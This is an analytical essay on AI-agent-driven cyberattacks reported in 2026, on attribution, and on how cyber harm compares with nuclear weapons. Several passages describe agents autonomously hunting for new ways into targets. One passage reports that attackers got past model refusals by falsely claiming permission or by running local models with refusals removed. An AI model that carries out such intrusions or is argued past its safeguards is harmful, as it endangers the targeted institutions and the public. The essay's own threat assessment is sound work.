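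Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported behavior that supports Dream's description of the agents. It observed an attacker's Hermes agent that, after its first attempts failed, searched by itself for known flaws in ten families of products and switched to more valuable ones. The campaign did little damage, but Unit 42 concluded that the agent could carry out an attack from start to finish. Dream's account of agents that look for another way in is therefore credible even without access to the archive.

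Autonomy did not make the attacks especially fast. Cardiet compares the four days in Taiwan with another intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, which took under ten hours. In that one, a person set the objectives and made the important decisions while agents did the work. The targets were too different for a fair comparison of speed, but the contrast suggests that a person who gives agents precise goals can be more dangerous than agents left alone.

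### The October firewall report

Dream's second major case of the year involved a more skilled attacker, but the evidence of AI use was much weaker. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an attacker who took full control of 25 firewalls (devices that filter traffic entering a network) in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attacker then focused on three firewalls in what Dream calls a "US government-affiliated environment" and extracted login details from the network behind them.

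Dream says it discovered the campaign on 25 October with Hero's help. It published the next day, which left little time for anyone else to check the findings. Dream withheld the name of the firewall's maker for security reasons, which is sensible but makes the findings even harder to check.

The attacker began with about 19,000 possible targets and compromised 25 servers, or 0.13%. The 19,000 came from a search engine for internet-connected devices, and the attack worked only on certain versions of the firewall's software, so the percentage doesn't measure how often the attack failed. When searching takes almost no effort, an attacker can discard nearly all the results, and three useful servers may be enough.

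Dream opens the report by calling the operation an apparently "Chinese AI-assisted campaign". It found Claude Code on the attacker's infrastructure, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also thought the style and consistency of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. But the report is more trustworthy than its opening line, because Dream acknowledges that it has "no direct evidence" that AI wrote the scripts or the attack itself, and says the operation does not appear to have been fully autonomous.

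Chinese models are also poor evidence of a Chinese attacker, since anyone can use them, as the Kazakhstan-linked Silent Lynx did.

In Dream's two cases, the more autonomous attack was the less sophisticated one. The agents in Taiwan guessed passwords and found forgotten test pages, while the attacker in the other case had a custom, non-public version of a difficult exploit and had tested it in a laboratory.

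Dream's other reports concern more traditional threats. They describe hackers who sent malicious updates through the eScan antivirus service in Southeast Asia in January 2026, a spying campaign that used fake diplomatic briefings to target officials, and the use of a missile-alert app to gather intelligence. All three worked by abusing people's trust, which doesn't require AI. In May, Dream announced four flaws in ScadaBR, open-source software for monitoring industrial equipment, after reporting them to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Anyone with the software can check that finding, unlike the Taiwan archive.

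### Two other operators

Two reports from other companies describe similar attacks in more detail. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, published in October, describes one operator who ran 66 operations with AI agents between 24 September and 14 October. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's legislature, Indonesia's intelligence agency and many companies. The operator gained at least some access in 48 cases, or 73%. That figure is not comparable with Dream's 0.13%, because VULONE counted organisations the operator had chosen to attack, while Dream counted devices that turned up in a search.

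Dream concluded from the Taiwan case that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed" while the cost of defence has not. VULONE's data helps to test this claim. It estimates that its operator's agents used 36.7 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $36,700, or about $765 for each of the 48 successes. The operator spread the work over several subscription accounts to pay less.

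So Dream is probably right about the cost of attacking. The other half of its claim is less convincing, at least for Taiwan, where removing test pages and banning predictable passwords would have closed some of the main ways in. Neither fix is expensive, though finding every such mistake across a whole government is harder.

The second report, Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November), describes one person in Taiwan who used twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The operator stole medical and personal data, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers. But the agents often made mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. The operator had told them not to ask for help, and they skipped a Honduran military base as outside their assignment.

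Commercial models repeatedly refused to help this operator find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-source models also refused, and even responded with lectures about cyber law. Their refusals are a counterexample to Hulio's description of Chinese models, although GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. The operator had to use local models with the refusals removed, which worked less well. The BOSSAI operator never satisfied several commercial models' requests for proof that the work was legal. The Taiwan attackers also met refusals at first but got past them by claiming to have permission, so some guardrails may stop only people who don't think to lie.

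None of these reports identifies its operator as the one in another report. The Taiwan attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, while VULONE's operator used a framework called Cairn. VULONE found a Chinese-speaking operator who wanted money and had no visible state backing. That operator's targets included systems linked to Taiwan's justice ministry, from which hackers took personnel records in July, but many attackers would be interested in that ministry. Dream's October attacker was active in some of the same weeks as VULONE's and also reached servers in Taiwan, but used different tools. These are most likely separate operators, though hackers can easily change frameworks, and only shared servers or accounts would settle the question.

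The BOSSAI case also shows why attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) requires caution. The operator was in Taiwan, but someone who saw only an attack on Taiwan's emergency services might reasonably have suspected Beijing.

### The attackers researchers get to see

Most of these cases became public because the attackers were careless. Dream found the Taiwan files in an online archive. VULONE's operator left a folder open to the internet for about two weeks, and more than 19,000 IP addresses requested files from it. CloudSEK discovered Silent Lynx the same way. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that researchers found the agent's logs on an exposed server while the hackers were still inside the ministry's network.

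Careful attackers are much less likely to appear in such a collection. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes one that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite, which spies on governments in Central Asia. The group appears to use AI to write and maintain seven families of spying software, and it regularly changes its servers and file names to avoid detection. Uren contrasts the group with the earlier campaign that Anthropic reported, which was noisy and made many errors.

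SilkParasite appears to use AI to build its tools and leave the hacking to people. If other professional spies do the same, AI agents carry out a smaller share of serious espionage by themselves than the public cases suggest. The share could also be larger, since a well-run autonomous attack would leave no archive for Dream to find. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the attack on Taiwan was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, only "the first one we've heard about".

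Victims' records would give a fairer picture, because victims sometimes detect careful intruders too. Taiwan's ministry says it has fully investigated the July attack, so it probably has the best evidence of how much of the work people did by hand, but it gave no breakdown in its August statement.

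## How much damage AI-enabled attacks could do to a nation

Some people who warn about AI-enabled hacking compare it to weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, called AI models with advanced hacking skills "cyber nuclear weapons". No known public source shows Hulio or Dream making this comparison. The closest statements come from Kurz, Dream's president, and they are much milder and were already true before hackers had AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes him as saying that attacks on critical infrastructure "can cause real human damage". In July 2026 he told Fox Business that such attacks could create a lot of chaos in society, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *La inquietante predicción del excanciller austríaco sobre la IA* (2026).

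The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned in December 2026 that AI would let hackers disrupt energy and water networks and, as a separate danger, that it would help people develop weapons of mass destruction, according to the Israeli technology site People and Computers. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had warned in July of an "AI version of Hiroshima", but Kronen Zeitung's *Ministerin warnt vor „KI-Version von Hiroshima“* (2026) presents this as a warning about AI in general.

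### Comparing cyberattacks with nuclear weapons

The comparison is weakest on deaths. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people by the end of 1945. Officials have linked few deaths to cyberattacks, including that of a patient in London.

On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals, and demanded a ransom. The hospitals could not match blood for transfusions as quickly as usual, and they postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later the NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

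Counting only such cases misses some deaths, because death certificates rarely mention late test results. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared patients who were already in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times and places. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people on Medicare, public insurance mainly for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021. An attack on many hospitals at once could kill far more, but matching Hiroshima's death toll would take more than a thousand times that six-year estimate.

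The speed of cyberattacks and nuclear weapons is harder to compare, because a nuclear weapon destroys its target in seconds, while hackers may prepare for months before anything stops working. AI shortens that preparation. The technology chief of the security company Trellix thinks defenders must now detect threats within 15 minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. Trellix sells threat detection, so there is some reason to doubt the exact number.

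A cyberattack can do damage over a wider area than a bomb. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive code, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread to companies around the world within hours, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. But most of this damage was reversible. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

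Zhou's comparison, if anything, understates how easily AI can spread. Anyone with an internet connection and some computers can obtain an open-weight model, whereas a country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from plants that inspectors and satellites can look for.

Identifying the attacker also takes longer. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and the Ukrainian power cuts in October 2020, almost five years after the first of those cuts. An attacker who expects its identity to stay in doubt for years has less reason to fear punishment.

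That weakens deterrence, and so does the need for secrecy. Liran Antebi, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, says in Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world* that nuclear weapons were a visible threat that kept the world in mutual fear for decades. A state cannot display a zero-day in the same way, because its rival would fix the flaw. But conventional force can still deter a cyberattack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to a major attack and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". That threat is more convincing to a government than to a criminal gang.

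### From entering a network to causing physical harm

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. They had got in months earlier through phishing emails, then stolen logins and studied how the operators ran the grid. That day they remotely opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers, damaged the software of the devices that connected control rooms to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the power cuts. Crews restored the power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

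The second attack, on 17 December 2016, took a transmission substation near Kyiv offline for a little over an hour and cut about a fifth of the city's power. This time a program called Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers by itself, so automation in such attacks predates today's AI agents. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had wanted to do much more damage. They tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can destroy it, so that restoring the power might wreck the equipment, but that part failed because of a coding mistake.

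An attacker who controls a computer at a power company still has to learn what each command does to the machinery at that site. Two water plants, for example, can use the same controller for quite different pumps. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

Safety systems are the next obstacle for attackers. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which stop the plant when conditions become dangerous. Their software triggered a shutdown, which costs money but is what the safety system is supposed to do. The investigation that followed exposed the hackers.

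Damaged control equipment doesn't always cause a power cut. In December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and made some of their controllers unusable. Operators lost remote contact with the sites, but the sites kept producing electricity, according to Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska.

To cause a long crisis, the attacker must therefore prevent recovery. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI will help adversaries get deep into sensitive systems, cut the power and disable the backups, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 tried some of this, but crews restored power manually.

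AI should help hackers most with learning about the equipment. A model can read thousands of pages of manuals quickly, explain an unfamiliar controller and write code for it. But manuals don't describe how a particular plant is wired, so hackers would still need its drawings or a long time inside its network. The agents in Taiwan learned by trial and error, but in a power station a wrong guess could trip a safety system and alert the staff. Those agents also scanned a nuclear safety agency's websites, which is far from operating a reactor.

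### Water plants and supermarket refrigerators

Hulio cites attacks on water facilities in Israel and the United States as evidence that Iran has become a global threat. He does not say which attacks he means, and the best-known ones came well before the date he gives for Iran's rise through AI. In April 2020, hackers tried to interfere with the controls of several Israeli water facilities, an attempt widely blamed on Iran. Israeli officials said it did not affect the water supply.

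In November 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, took over an Israeli-made controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Many controllers of that brand still used the default password, 1111. Staff switched to manual operation, and residents kept their water. The following month an attack on Israeli-made equipment in County Mayo, Ireland, left about 180 homes without water for two days. Causing this harm took very little skill and no AI.

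In December 2026, Recorded Future reported signs that CyberAv3ngers was using AI, which suggests the group may soon be able to do more damage. The Yeshiva World's *AI THREAT* describes the concern that AI could help Iranian hackers understand industrial equipment faster and cause physical damage. So far the evidence shows only preparation, and Recorded Future did not link any physical damage to the group's use of AI.

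On 9 November 2026 the French government blamed an organisation linked to the Revolutionary Guards for an attack that disrupted supermarket refrigeration equipment. Hulio brought up the case with reporters the next day. Neither his remarks nor 박's summary of the French statement mentions AI, so it is unknown whether AI played any part.

Hulio called the choice of target politically very strange. He guessed that there was a lot behind it, even though he thinks Iran usually acts without a strategic plan. The attackers may have chosen the refrigerators because they were easy to reach. Spoiled food in one shop is a nuisance, but refrigerators failing across a whole chain, or in warehouses that store medicines, would be much more serious.

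### What attackers want

Hulio sorts the main attackers by motive. He says China spies quietly, Iran does whatever it can, and North Korea wants money, so it paralyses systems and demands a ransom. In his account, Russia treats hacking as a branch of its military and tries to cause physical damage by attacking targets such as oil and gas facilities and even traffic lights.

This is a useful rough guide, and Russia's record in Ukraine fits it well. His description of China is too narrow, because China can move quietly and still be preparing to do damage. In February 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had been breaking into American power, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. These companies had little value for ordinary spying.

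Criminals who only want money can hurt patients as badly as a hostile state can, even if they never think about patients at all. When Qilin attacked Synnovis for a ransom, London's hospitals lost much of their blood testing for months.

Several states could probably cause power cuts in a rival's territory today, but they hardly ever do so outside a war. An attack exposes access that took years to build, and it invites retaliation. AI makes access easier to gain but doesn't reduce the harm from retaliation. So even if all fifty of Hulio's countries had the skill, that wouldn't mean they were all about to attack.

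Having more potential attackers makes it more likely that one of them has little to lose. Jen Easterly, who later led the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expressed this fear in Fortune (2018), describing a "scary scenario" in which non-state actors get powerful hacking tools and attack air traffic control. Attackers' intentions can also change in a week, while a defender may need years to replace old equipment.

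Some damage might be unintended. The former officials Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate major attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI systems that carry out attacks, detect them and inform the people who decide how to respond. A false alarm in a crisis could do more harm than the attack itself, especially between nuclear powers.

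### How bad officials expect it to be

Yossi Karadi, Israel's cyber chief, has one of the most pessimistic views. He told Calcalist that "we are moments before the first real cyberwar", in which nobody fires a shot. Commit's *AI, Cyber, and the Dawn of a New Kind of War* (2025) describes his scenario of a "digital siege", in which a powerful adversary uses AI to disrupt infrastructure, banks, health services and communications at the same time until the country surrenders.

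AI makes it more plausible that attackers could hit many sectors at once, because AI agents can do some of the work that used to take many skilled teams. But a siege also has to last while engineers repair the damage as fast as they can. In December 2023 Russian hackers wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service. Kyivstar restored service within days, and Ukraine kept fighting. Russia's missiles and drones have done far more lasting damage to Ukraine's power supply than its hackers have.

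Israel's own experience is also hard to fit with Karadi's "moments before". On 10 November 2026 ZDNet Korea reported an Israeli statement that the country faces thousands of cyberattacks a day and that its critical systems had suffered no damage in three years. Those years included wars with Iran, which had strong reasons to attack those systems. But Israel was assessing its own defences, and its claim depends heavily on what counts as damage. In November 2023 hackers stole patient records from Ziv hospital in northern Israel, which harmed the patients but didn't stop the hospital's work. Israel blamed Iran and Hezbollah. Israel also defends itself better than most countries, so its record is weak evidence of how a small state with a neglected water network would fare.

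Easterly's more recent view is that AI mostly scales up existing weaknesses. In *The End of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, she blamed weak American defences largely on badly made software and argued that AI could help fix it. Her view fits the public record better than Karadi's scenario does, because the default passwords in Pennsylvania and the forgotten test pages in Taiwan were there before any AI model found them.

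Easterly's explanation isn't entirely reassuring, because countries have a huge number of old weaknesses and AI could exploit many of them together. But if it is right, a series of costly disruptions is more likely than a single crippling attack. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, likewise expects a major attack to hit a limited part of the economy, according to Axios. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), the researcher Sella Nevo calls cyberattacks the most imminent danger from AI, "even if it's not the worst-case scenario".

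### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them. When Anthropic first limited access to Mythos, partners such as Microsoft and Google could use it to search their own systems before adversaries had anything similar (Fortune, 2026). Defenders also have the source code and can check their own networks without having to hide. Most of the panellists in Digital Watch's *Cyber Defenders in the Age of AI* expected two difficult years, after which defenders would have the advantage.

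Karadi told Calcalist that he wants AI agents to handle everything from preventing attacks to closing an incident. But in October 2026, according to People and Computers, he warned world leaders that people were close to losing control of AI agents and models. An agent allowed to shut down part of a hospital network to stop an intruder could cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that automated defences will struggle to keep up because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do, People and Computers reports. A criminal can let an AI agent try something reckless on a stranger's network, while a water company has to know that a change won't stop its pumps.

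Slow patching is a bigger problem than slow discovery of flaws. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later WannaCry, ransomware that the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used that flaw to hit hospitals across England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Finding the flaw faster would not have helped, because the fix already existed. Industrial equipment is often patched even more slowly, since it may run for decades and operators can install updates only when they stop the plant. If AI can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, each delay becomes more dangerous.

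The head of the security company Check Point thinks AI attacks on critical infrastructure are "already happening". The first remedy in The Jerusalem Post's *Software company chief warns threat of AI cyber warfare already here* is for organisations to update their software regularly, which is sound advice. Few water companies can replace their equipment in months, but the Five Eyes agencies warned that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, according to USSC, an Australian research centre.

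The benefits of defensive AI will probably be uneven. A large bank or software company can afford the best models and has staff to act on the flaws they find, but a small hospital or rural water company may have one person to deal with a list of a thousand flaws. More than 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in August 2026 that hospitals and water facilities were at particular risk, according to Ynet.

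Hulio told reporters that the whole concept of cybersecurity had been "that you protect against the past", and that defenders now need to prepare for "unknown unknowns". That is a fair point about zero-days, but most of the physical disruption described here came through known weaknesses. Utilities can also limit the effects of unknown ones by keeping manual controls working, storing backups where an intruder cannot reach them, and practising how to run without computers. Ukraine's crews could close the breakers by hand in 2015 partly because their grid was old enough to allow it. A country that removes manual controls when it modernises its grid may find the next attack much harder to recover from.
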